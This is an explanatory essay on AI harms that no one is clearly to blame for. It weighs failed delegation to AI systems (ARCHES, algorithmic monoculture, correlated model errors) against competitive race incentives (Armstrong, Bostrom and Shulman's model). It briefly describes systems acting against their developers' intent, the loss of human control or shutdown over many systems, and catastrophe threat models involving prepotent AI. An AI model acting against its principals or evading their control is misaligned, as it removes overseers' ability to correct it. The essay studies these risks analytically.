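# AI harms without a culpable actor: failed delegation or competitive incentives?

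## What does it mean for an AI harm to have no culpable actor?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, someone is often plainly to blame, such as a fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account or an engineer who ships a product that failed its tests. Researchers on AI risk have also described harms that no one wanted and no single mistake explains, where the people involved acted much as others in their place would have. One explanation traces these harms to delegation, which here means a person or organisation handing an AI system a task and some discretion over how to do it. Another traces them to competition, which can push careful people into choices they would rather avoid.

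A culpable actor is a person or organisation that others can fairly blame for a harm because they intended it, were reckless (knowingly ran an unjustified risk) or were negligent (failed to take the care they should have). A harm has no culpable actor when AI helped cause it and nobody meets that standard. In a messier and probably more common case, several people did something wrong, but their faults are far too small to account for the damage.

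### Cause, blame and liability

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites four senses of "responsible" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed in 1968. Arguments about AI tend to shift from one sense to another.

Causing a harm is the least demanding of these relations. A person is usually said to cause a harm if it would not have happened but for something they did or failed to do. The engineer who wrote a car's braking software, the owner who switched it on and the official who licensed it may all be causes of one crash. The political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out the standard conditions for blame, which are that the person's act or omission was among the causes and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Both excuses have limits. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance does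 not excuse anyone who arranged not to know or ought to have found out, and an official who pleads "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept a penalty, and a legal system can impose it without finding fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the damage its defective product does, however careful it was. Thompson similarly argues that a society can fine organisations whether or not philosophers agree that they are moral agents. So the victims of a harm with no culpable actor may still receive compensation, and a payment does not show that anyone did wrong.

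### Accident, misuse and structure

For years, writers on the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse and accident. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when someone spreads a fake video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when, for instance, designers give a system the wrong objective. It was partly meant to shift discussion from speculation about superintelligence to engineering problems that researchers could work on.

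The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents misses a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for wrongdoers. The chain is often much longer. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody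 misused them.

AI might have effects of this kind. Suppose it let one state track another's missile submarines. The second state, fearing it could no longer retaliate after an attack, would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI system. Competitive pressure can also affect how AI is built, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that it partly explains the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018.

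They separate the perspectives by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm. It could in cases of misuse or accident, for example if a malicious user lost access or an engineer took more care. In structural cases, the level of risk would stay much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

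An invented case shows how the test works. Ten firms sell AI driving systems to hauliers, and each equips 1,000 lorries. An extra month of testing before release would cut serious crashes from five a year per 1,000 lorries to one. All ten firms skip it because hauliers buy whichever system comes out first, and there are 50 serious crashes a year. If one firm does the testing, it releases a month late and 900 of its 1,000 lorries go to rivals. The total then falls only to about 49.6, rather than the 46 it would reach if the firm kept its customers. If all ten firms tested, the total would be 10. One firm testing alone makes almost no difference, so the risk is structural.

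The test applies to the level of risk rather than to each crash, since a particular lorry might well have got home safely if its supplier had tested. It also depends on who counts as an agent. A transport ministry could bring the total down to 10 on its own by making the month of testing compulsory, so the test makes sense only for agents inside the competition.

The test also does not settle who is to blame. If the managers of all ten firms know the crash figures, each of them is knowingly selling a more dangerous product to stay in business, so the risk is structural and there are culpable actors at all ten firms. The literature does not always distinguish structural risk from the absence of blame. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, uses a version of the 2019 test to define structural risks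 as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. (Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its principal wants, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.) But a diagram in the same paper describes these risks as ones where "no single agent is at fault", which is a much stronger claim, about blame.

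Shah and colleagues list structural risks beside misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes (the system does not know that it will cause harm). They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also omits them from its proposed list of what outside auditors should examine, which is understandable when an audit covers one company at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes systemic risks alongside misuse and malfunctions, but it defines them by the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy and does not include a counterfactual condition.

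*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far. That description is an aside about what might happen when agents replace human operators on a large scale, so it has little bearing on whether competitive pressure has already contributed to harms that look like ordinary accidents.

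### How blame can run out

The oldest reason for thinking that a harm might have nobody to blame is the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that blaming only the people at the top, or blaming everyone collectively, distorted the idea of responsibility, and he defended personal responsibility as the better approach. People often cite "many hands" as if it showed that nobody is responsible, which is nearly the opposite of his argument.

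Thompson's later work addresses an excuse the lorry makers could offer, that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. This may well be true, since people in organisations are often replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then no one is responsible for something that all of them did. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to produce the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. On that rule, a firm cannot excuse itself by pointing to its nine rivals. Nor should a verdict of "structural" be read as an acquittal, because the single-agent test rests on the same counterfactual as the excuse.

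He also argues that managers can be culpable for a particular failure they could not have foreseen, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. His example is a job with strong incentives to finish fast, where the risk to safety rises. This is awkward for a theory that explains harm by competitive pressure, because the pressure, if it is common knowledge, should alert managers to that risk.

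Thompson accepts that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame for an oil spill or a financial crisis, the damage exceeds the sum of their faults. He proposes appointing people who will be responsible for correcting the organisation's design. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) formally defines a decision procedure as having a responsibility gap if it can end badly with no participant counterfactually responsible, which roughly means that no one had the power to prevent the outcome. Some procedures have no such gap, so a group can sometimes avoid the problem by changing how it decides.

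In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, a computer scientist at the University of Kassel, gave a different reason, and this one does concern machines. He argues that responsibility requires control, and control requires some ability to predict. With an ordinary device, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified is responsible for the results. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that teaches itself which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so. The programmer can truthfully say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle based the fatal decision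 on what it had learned on Mars.

Matthias adds that designers cannot eliminate errors from systems that learn by trial and error while in use, because the systems improve by making them. He concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

The loss of the vehicle in the hole has no culpable actor and involves no competition, so a harm can lack a culprit without being structural. It is less clear how far the argument extends. A manufacturer who cannot predict a particular error can still predict that there will be errors, and Matthias allows in a note that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. He calls that a different point, but it looks like the main one for most commercial AI, because releasing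 a system whose mistakes nobody can foresee in detail is an ordinary human decision that others can judge.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias drew the problem too narrowly. Bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machine learning, and in their view AI creates new versions of these gaps and makes them more visible. Their example is a car whose driver shares control with software from several companies. The software learns from other drivers' data, and several agencies write the rules. Each person involved might act wrongly and still have a legitimate excuse. The problem of many hands can arise even within a single act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent's behaviour may combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output and the responses from tools and other agents.

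According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), deflationists maintain that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. That may be true for compensation, since insurers and courts already deal with losses that are nobody's fault. It is less convincing for prevention because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, people who can count on a good excuse have less reason to take care.

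### Are developers in a race negligent?

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, rejects the idea that large AI risks have no one to blame. In a short post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) criticizes both categories as descriptions of existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. He argues that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when practically nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects reckless and negligent deployment by somewhat selfish people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He also says that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, so he evidently sees no conflict between a structural cause and a blameworthy developer.

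A comment on Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) uses legal distinctions to rank harms from most to least culpable: intended harm, a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect (recklessness), a chance that one should have known about (negligence), and a true accident, which no one could have expected the person to anticipate. A developer who believes that its product might cause a catastrophe, and releases it because a rival otherwise would, is reckless on this scale. Recklessness ranks above negligence, so Krueger's word "negligent" is, if anything, too mild.

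Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the words suggest the opposite to him. When a company deploys a product, he said, "accident" invites blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. To him, "structural" seems to imply that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded the point but still preferred the structural description, because without it people conclude that developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will keep pushing them to be less careful.

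Steven Byrnes, another participant, did not see why calling a harm an "accident" should excuse anybody, since a person who drives with eyes closed for a dare and hits a shop has had an accident but is still to blame. He agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover every case. If two countries each use advanced AI to try to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, both systems did what their owners wanted, but he would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

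Much of this exchange is about the connotations of words, and Shah's reply is fair about usage but doesn't answer Krueger's substantive charge. The best defence for a developer in a race would be compulsion, and Thompson's treatment of that excuse suggests asking which alternatives were realistically open. A firm that could have pressed for a common rule, or disclosed what it knew, has a weaker defence than one whose withdrawal would only have handed the market to a more careless competitor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that failure doesn't require negligence. It draws on three earlier technological disasters to argue that AI organisations can drift towards failure through their ordinary internal dynamics while completing every safety process. Even then, someone who has read about those disasters can no longer fully plead ignorance.

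Clarke's position changed during the argument. In the 2022 essay, Clarke treated structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk. Krueger objected that the essay still let the Uber engineers off too lightly by describing the crash as partly an accident. Clarke mostly agreed, and began to doubt the vocabulary itself. Failures can result from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. One could classify each case by its main cause, but it is unclear what makes a cause the main one, and Clarke had come to find the exercise more confusing than useful. Clarke's doubt about sorting cases seems right, but one can still ask how much each cause contributed and what would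 have happened without it.

### The two accounts

On the delegation account, harms without a culpable actor come mainly from failures in handing tasks to AI systems. A system may serve its own principal badly, or many systems may each serve their principals well and still produce a result that none of the principals wanted. The second case, called multi/multi delegation, is central to ARCHES, the research agenda that Andrew Critch and Krueger published in 2020. On the incentive account, the harms come mainly from rewards and threats that would push almost anyone in the actors' place towards the same risky choice. Economists and others have studied these incentives in formal models of races between AI developers. Someone who favoured the delegation account would study the lorry market by asking what the hauliers had handed over, to how many systems, and how those systems interact on the road.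 Someone who favoured the incentive account would first ask why no firm could do the month of testing unless its competitors did too.

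## How does the delegation account explain such harms?

The delegation account takes its vocabulary from a research agenda on how AI might lead to human extinction. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sorted 29 proposed research directions by how many people delegate tasks to how many systems. They preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because it is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear for several systems and several people. The choice of word also matters for blame, because Critch and Krueger treat people as the ones who act and who answer for the tasks they hand over, and avoid assuming that an AI system has its own point of view.

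### Four cases and three abilities

In single/single delegation, one principal uses one system, as when a shopkeeper has a program answer customers' emails. A company running a fleet of delivery robots is an example of single/multi delegation, and a committee directing one system is an example of multi/single delegation. Examples of multi/multi delegation include a road full of self-driving cars with different owners and a market where many firms trade by algorithm. An institution can count as one principal if it is organised enough to behave like one person, though Critch and Krueger leave open when that is true.

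On the delegation account, successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to it what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining hold of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down. In the account's analogy, a chief executive needs to know what a new employee can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building pass if he starts to behave erratically.

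Even a single AI system is hard to understand. Critch and Krueger cite researchers who built a toy turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle, a mistake nobody would have predicted from how people see. With many systems, the principal also has to understand what they pass to one another and how they behave as a group. A committee using one system is only slightly worse off than a single user, although its members may hesitate to propose a shutdown if they suspect that the system can find out what they said in private. When companies have separate systems, one company may need to understand another's, but the owner has reasons to keep it private and may allow only a few chances to inspect it.

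Instruction also gets harder when there are several systems or several principals. The owner of a fleet has to divide the work and set rules that stop one unit from pursuing the goal in a way that disrupts the others. Members of a committee may disagree about facts as well as aims, and the system needs a plan that all of them can accept. In the multi/multi case, a system should carry out its own principal's instructions without interfering too much with everyone else. When two self-driving cars meet, each has to accommodate the other while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep that passenger as a customer. A city of such cars also has to avoid causing traffic jams that no passenger wanted.

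Shutting down one machine is usually simple, but the same command can be dangerous when it goes to a whole group. A hospital can manage when one doctor stays home with a cold, but not when all its doctors stay home on the same day. A partial shutdown may be worse. Taking off is normally safe for a pilot, for example, but it is very unsafe if the air traffic controllers have stopped work. Critch and Krueger list these problems for single/multi control and, unusually for their agenda, offer no research direction that would solve them. Several principals must also settle who may order a shutdown, and any one of them might modify its own system in a way that endangers the rest.

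Six years later, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, described a similar loss of control when AI agents work across organisations. An organisation that governs every agent can change any of them. When several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none can change every agent, and the open internet has no central authority. Failures can then arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply. On the delegation account, such harms can lack a culprit because every organisation may have properly managed everything within its power. Reid and colleagues also say that misaligned incentives become a source of new failures once several organisations are involved, so in practice the two accounts often apply to the same deployment.

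### How one system becomes many

Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk before 2020 concerned one person and one system. Critch and Krueger thought this focus could mislead, because such cases are unlikely to last long. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will have incentives to seek a share of control over it, or its creators and others will have incentives to reproduce it.

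They describe four pathways. Outsiders will want to own or share control of the system because it can do so much. Its creators may fall out over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter. The creators can also make money by selling copies. Finally, other research groups that see what is possible will want to match it, for profit or out of intellectual interest.

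Incentives drive all of these pathways except the quarrel among the creators, and even that quarrel grows sharper as the stakes rise. The incentive account is therefore needed to explain how the delegation account's central case arises. The two accounts differ on what happens once there are many systems. On the incentive account, the pressure that multiplied the systems goes on to push their owners into risky choices, whereas on the delegation account harm can follow even if that pressure stops.

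The thesis implies that progress in AI safety research can contribute to harm. Suppose researchers find a much better way to make one system serve one person (the single/single case), and companies promptly release several systems for different customers. Errors are likely because each company designed its system around its own users and did not account for how the systems would affect each other. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Knowledge about the single/single case helps with the harder cases, but products built on that knowledge can put people into a multi/multi case, with many people and many systems, that nobody yet understands. Critch and Krueger add that better single/single methods might make competing developers more willing to deploy, which would make a race worse.

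None of this shows that multi/multi delegation will go badly. On the optimistic view Critch and Krueger describe, people will coordinate their use of powerful systems by ordinary political means, as they did when the Montreal Protocol restricted ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, technology can advance beyond its users' ability to manage it, as in the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and the slaughter of the First World War. Critch and Krueger don't choose between these views, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to prepare. The multiplicity thesis is therefore a claim about how many systems there will be, and the claim that having many systems causes harm needs separate support.

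### When no team built the dangerous whole

Critch and Krueger worry about a catastrophe involving what they call prepotent AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop or reverse even if they all agreed to. They call such technology misaligned if humans could not survive it.

Their classification of how this could happen has two tiers. The first covers the deployment failures themselves, sorted by the developers' part in them. If no single team was mainly responsible for the technology, the case is one of uncoordinated development. If one team was responsible, it may have failed to recognise either that the technology was prepotent or that it was misaligned. It may have understood the danger but lost control of the technology through a leak, a theft or some later change. Otherwise, it deployed the technology voluntarily.

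Uncoordinated development comes closest to a harm without a culpable actor. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning projects online, which is not prepotent because it lacks one crucial ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system finds it and uses it to acquire that ability. Neither group built the dangerous system alone, and nobody had tried to make the combination safe. They compare the build-up of such components to pollution, and they want trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

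The people in this example are more open to blame than they first appear. Group A chose to release a system that could gain new abilities after its release, and others can judge that choice much as they can judge the sale of Matthias's learning lift. Critch and Krueger also allow that some members of both groups might have known what would follow and carried on because local incentives favoured it, as countries do with carbon emissions. Those members would have knowingly taken a risk. Only the version in which nobody knew or should have known has no culpable actor, and competition plays no part in that version.

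The second tier contains social conditions that make the first-tier failures more likely. One is the unsafe development race, in which two teams each hope that winning will bring wealth or power, and take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Teams that understand how hard alignment is may still move resources away from safety to stay ahead. Critch and Krueger connect races to every kind of failure in the first tier. Hurried teams are less likely to coordinate or notice danger, and they find it harder to secure their work. A losing military or terrorist group might even deploy its technology on purpose.

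Another of these conditions is economic displacement. Idealistic people might set up corporations run entirely by AI to make industries such as finance or mining more efficient. If these corporations supplied one another and could expand without human workers or customers, people would lose the bargaining power that trade gives them. Critch and Krueger also count this as uncoordinated development, since no one would have decided to create a machine economy. The remaining conditions are that people grow weaker or less competent by relying on AI, and that public discussion of the danger breaks down.

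The tiers are ordered by causal distance from the catastrophe, and races are one step further back than deployment failures. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche comparison suggests, a cause further back can matter more than the last one. If races caused most of the first-tier failures, the incentive account would be the better explanation. Critch himself has since written about processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever actors carry out the steps.

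### Failures without rivalry

The best evidence for the delegation account would be harm among people who are not competing. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have one ambulance, dispatched by the town's own AI system, and two emergency calls come in at the same moment. Both towns want both callers to get help. Each system sends its ambulance to the more serious call, as its town instructed, and the other caller waits. If reaching the serious call is worth 10 and reaching the other is worth 8, the towns get a total of 10 instead of 18. Neither town gains from the mistake, so changing their rewards would not prevent it. They need a shared rule or a way to exchange information.

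This failure also isn't structural by the single-agent test, because one ambulance could have prevented it by going to the other call. It therefore has no culpable actor, at least the first time, and is neither an accident in the usual sense, where a system malfunctions, nor a predicament like the lorry makers'.

Critch and Krueger expect such failures even among systems that serve one principal, with pollution or excessive energy use as possible side effects. They cite a 2012 survey by Matignon and colleagues that identified five coordination problems for machines that learn independently towards a common goal. One arises because each machine's surroundings change as the others learn. Reid and colleagues also devote part of their report to failures between agents that a single organisation governs.

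People who all delegate to the same system can also fail together, even if no systems interact. Researchers call this shared reliance on one algorithm algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the usual worry as a trade-off between better decisions in normal times and a risk of simultaneous failure when conditions change. It shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times.

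In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, but each sees only an imperfect ranking of the candidates' true value. A firm can get its ranking from its own human evaluator or from a more accurate algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak candidate second and both firms use it, the firm that chooses second will hire that candidate. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would hire the weak candidate only if the evaluator's ranking were also wrong.

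The proof compares five quantities. Write F(A) for the expected value of the person hired by the firm that chooses first, if it uses the algorithm, and F(H) if it uses a human. Write S(A,H) for what the firm choosing second expects if the first used the algorithm and it used a human, and so on for the other combinations. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains by adopting it too when F(A) + S(A,A) is greater than F(H) + S(A,H). If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the firm does better with an independent human ranking. As the algorithm improves, there comes a point where the two sums are equal. At that point:

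F(A) + S(A,A) = F(H) + S(A,H) < F(H) + S(H,H)

The left side is the firms' total value if both use the algorithm, and the right side is their total value if both use human evaluators. The inequality holds because a rival with a more accurate ranking tends to take a better candidate and leave a worse pool. If the algorithm is slightly better, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it whatever the other does, but their total value is still lower than if both had kept their human evaluators.

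The result depends on how errors in the rankings arise, and under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan computed were also modest. The loss was about 4% in an example with two firms, and in another with three firms, the average value of a hire fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. They left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is still at least half of the best achievable. The bound assumes that no candidate has negative value and that any ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit, so the guarantee is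 weakest when a shared algorithm has a strong systematic bias.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is weaker support for the delegation account than it may seem. The firms compete for the same people, and adopting the algorithm is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, so an advocate of the incentive account could attribute the result entirely to competition. The older worry about simultaneous failure, by contrast, does not depend on competition.

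Suppose ten hospitals in a region use ten different programs to sort emergency patients. Each program has a 2% chance a year of a day-long breakdown, during which neighbouring hospitals take the patients. All ten hospitals then switch to a better program with a 1% chance. The expected number of hospital breakdowns falls from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But if the fault lies in the program itself, all ten now break down together, and there is a 1% chance each year of a day when no neighbour can help, which used to be close to impossible. Each hospital made a sensible choice, and one switching back would barely help, so this risk is structural even though the hospitals aren't rivals.

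An advocate of the incentive account could reply that each hospital ignored an externality, a harm that its choice imposed on others. That diagnosis is right if the hospitals would have bought the program even had they realised that everyone else was buying it, because the extra danger fell mostly on other hospitals' patients. If realising this would have changed their choice, the problem was comprehension rather than incentives.

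### How much do models fail together?

Buying from different suppliers may not help the hospitals much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models of the kind used in chatbots. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Careful buyers would therefore tend to choose the models most likely to share mistakes.

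Random choice is a low baseline for judging how much models' errors overlap, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people's mistakes would cluster too. The reason for the overlap hardly matters to anyone harmed when ten systems fail together, but it does matter for prevention. If the systems fail together because the questions are hard, using a wider range of models will not help much.

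Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. But twenty firms with perfect judgement and the same job description would all interview the same quarter and turn away the other 75%, so applicants can be rejected everywhere because the firms all judge accurately or because they make the same errors.

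More recent evidence suggests that consulting several models is a poor safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark study from October 2026, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had each been right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. The study covers only one country's law and one kind of test, though its results match the pattern Kim and colleagues found.

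Shared errors may also spread when one system's output becomes another's input. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from outside when that answer resembles the model's usual mistakes. A source that shares the receiving model's weaknesses therefore does more damage than a source without them that is wrong equally often. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an undated explainer, adds that an overseer may not notice the error, because several systems making the same mistake look like several systems confirming a correct answer. Its main evidence is the study by Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't count as separate confirmation. All of this work concerns tests, simulations and theory, and none of it documents an actual disaster in which independent users of one model failed together.

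### Is the account true by definition?

Critch and Krueger remark that an existential catastrophe from AI could be seen as AI systems failing to "do what humans want", since people usually don't want humanity to die out. They use this to justify beginning with one person and one system, but argue at length that this is only a starting point. Someone who took the remark as the whole theory could explain any harm as failed delegation, including the lorry crashes and the war produced by a security dilemma (a situation in which each side's defences make the other less safe), because nobody wanted either. But if every consequence of competition counts as a delegation failure, no case can favour the incentive account over the delegation account, or the delegation account over the incentive account.

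Some of their other definitions carry the same risk. They define "misaligned" technology as technology that humanity could not survive, so a weapon that killed everyone exactly as its owner ordered would count as misaligned. The categories in the first tier also cover every possible case, because voluntary deployment includes every case the others don't. That is useful in a checklist for developers, but it means that placing a catastrophe in the first tier would be no evidence that poor delegation was its main cause.

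To be testable, the account must claim more narrowly that these harms come mainly from weak comprehension, instruction or control, or from systems that nobody has equipped to work together. It then predicts that fixing those weaknesses will reduce harm even if everyone's rewards stay the same. The two towns should do better once their dispatch systems can exchange information, and the ten hospitals should break down together less often if their programs have different weaknesses. Harm should also tend to rise as systems are added, even when they all serve the same aim.

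Critch and Krueger's riskiest prediction is that making each system serve its own principal better will at some point stop making the group safer, and may make it less safe. If it always made the group safer, their main reason for treating multi/multi delegation as a separate problem would disappear. The theory of delegation games later formalized this question by separating control failures, where a system serves its own principal badly, from cooperation failures, where the principals or their systems miss an outcome that would be better for them jointly.

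A narrower account also leaves some cases unexplained. The managers of the ten lorry firms knew the crash figures, their product worked as they expected, and any of them could have waited a month. Better comprehension, instruction or control would have changed nothing, so an advocate of the delegation account should concede that case to the incentive account. The same applies to Byrnes's two countries whose AI systems fight a war exactly as ordered, unless a better understanding of those systems would have shown both governments where the war was heading in time to stop it.

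## How does the incentive account explain such harms?

The lorry makers are the incentive account's typical case, since almost anyone in their managers' jobs would be similarly tempted to release early. To explain a harm this way, an advocate has to show that the risky choice was the better one for each actor, given what the others were doing. Most of the theory deals with races to build a technology first, security dilemmas between states, and markets where sellers do not pay for the damage they do.

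### Racing to build it first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds a system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

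A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a weak team gains little ground by skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, any team can overtake any other by taking slightly more risk, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions at all. (An equilibrium here is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own.)

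Suppose five teams are racing, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, or ε/2. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, or s, so the expected gain is sε/2. The reduction in safety does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so the expected loss is ε/5. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With two teams, the expected loss is ε/2, so the balance comes at s = 1 and there is no risk of disaster. Adding teams strengthens the incentive to lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so its own reduction in safety is less likely to cause harm.

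If one of the five teams took complete precautions while the others stayed at 0.4, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 3%, and the risk would fall only from 60% to 58%. The risk is therefore structural by the single-agent test. If all five took complete precautions, the risk would be zero and the most capable team would win. The most capable team also wins in equilibrium, because all the teams cut corners by the same amount, so the race increases the danger without changing who wins.

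The model's least intuitive result is that more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, again with µ = 2 and e = 1. If neither knows anything, both take complete precautions and the stronger team wins safely. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. The stronger team then wins at 0.7, with a 30% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team can work out exactly how much safety it would have to give up to overtake. If the stronger team stayed at 0.7, the weaker could win by going just below 0.3, and it would prefer an almost 30% chance of success to losing, which it values at 0. The stronger team therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.4, where the weaker team would need to abandon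 precautions entirely to overtake and would gain nothing by doing so. This raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

With public information, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Two exactly level teams would therefore be certain to cause a disaster. Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas give these risks when µ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
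|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but not when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When µ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should sometimes share what they know and sometimes keep it secret, but warn that secrecy can destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

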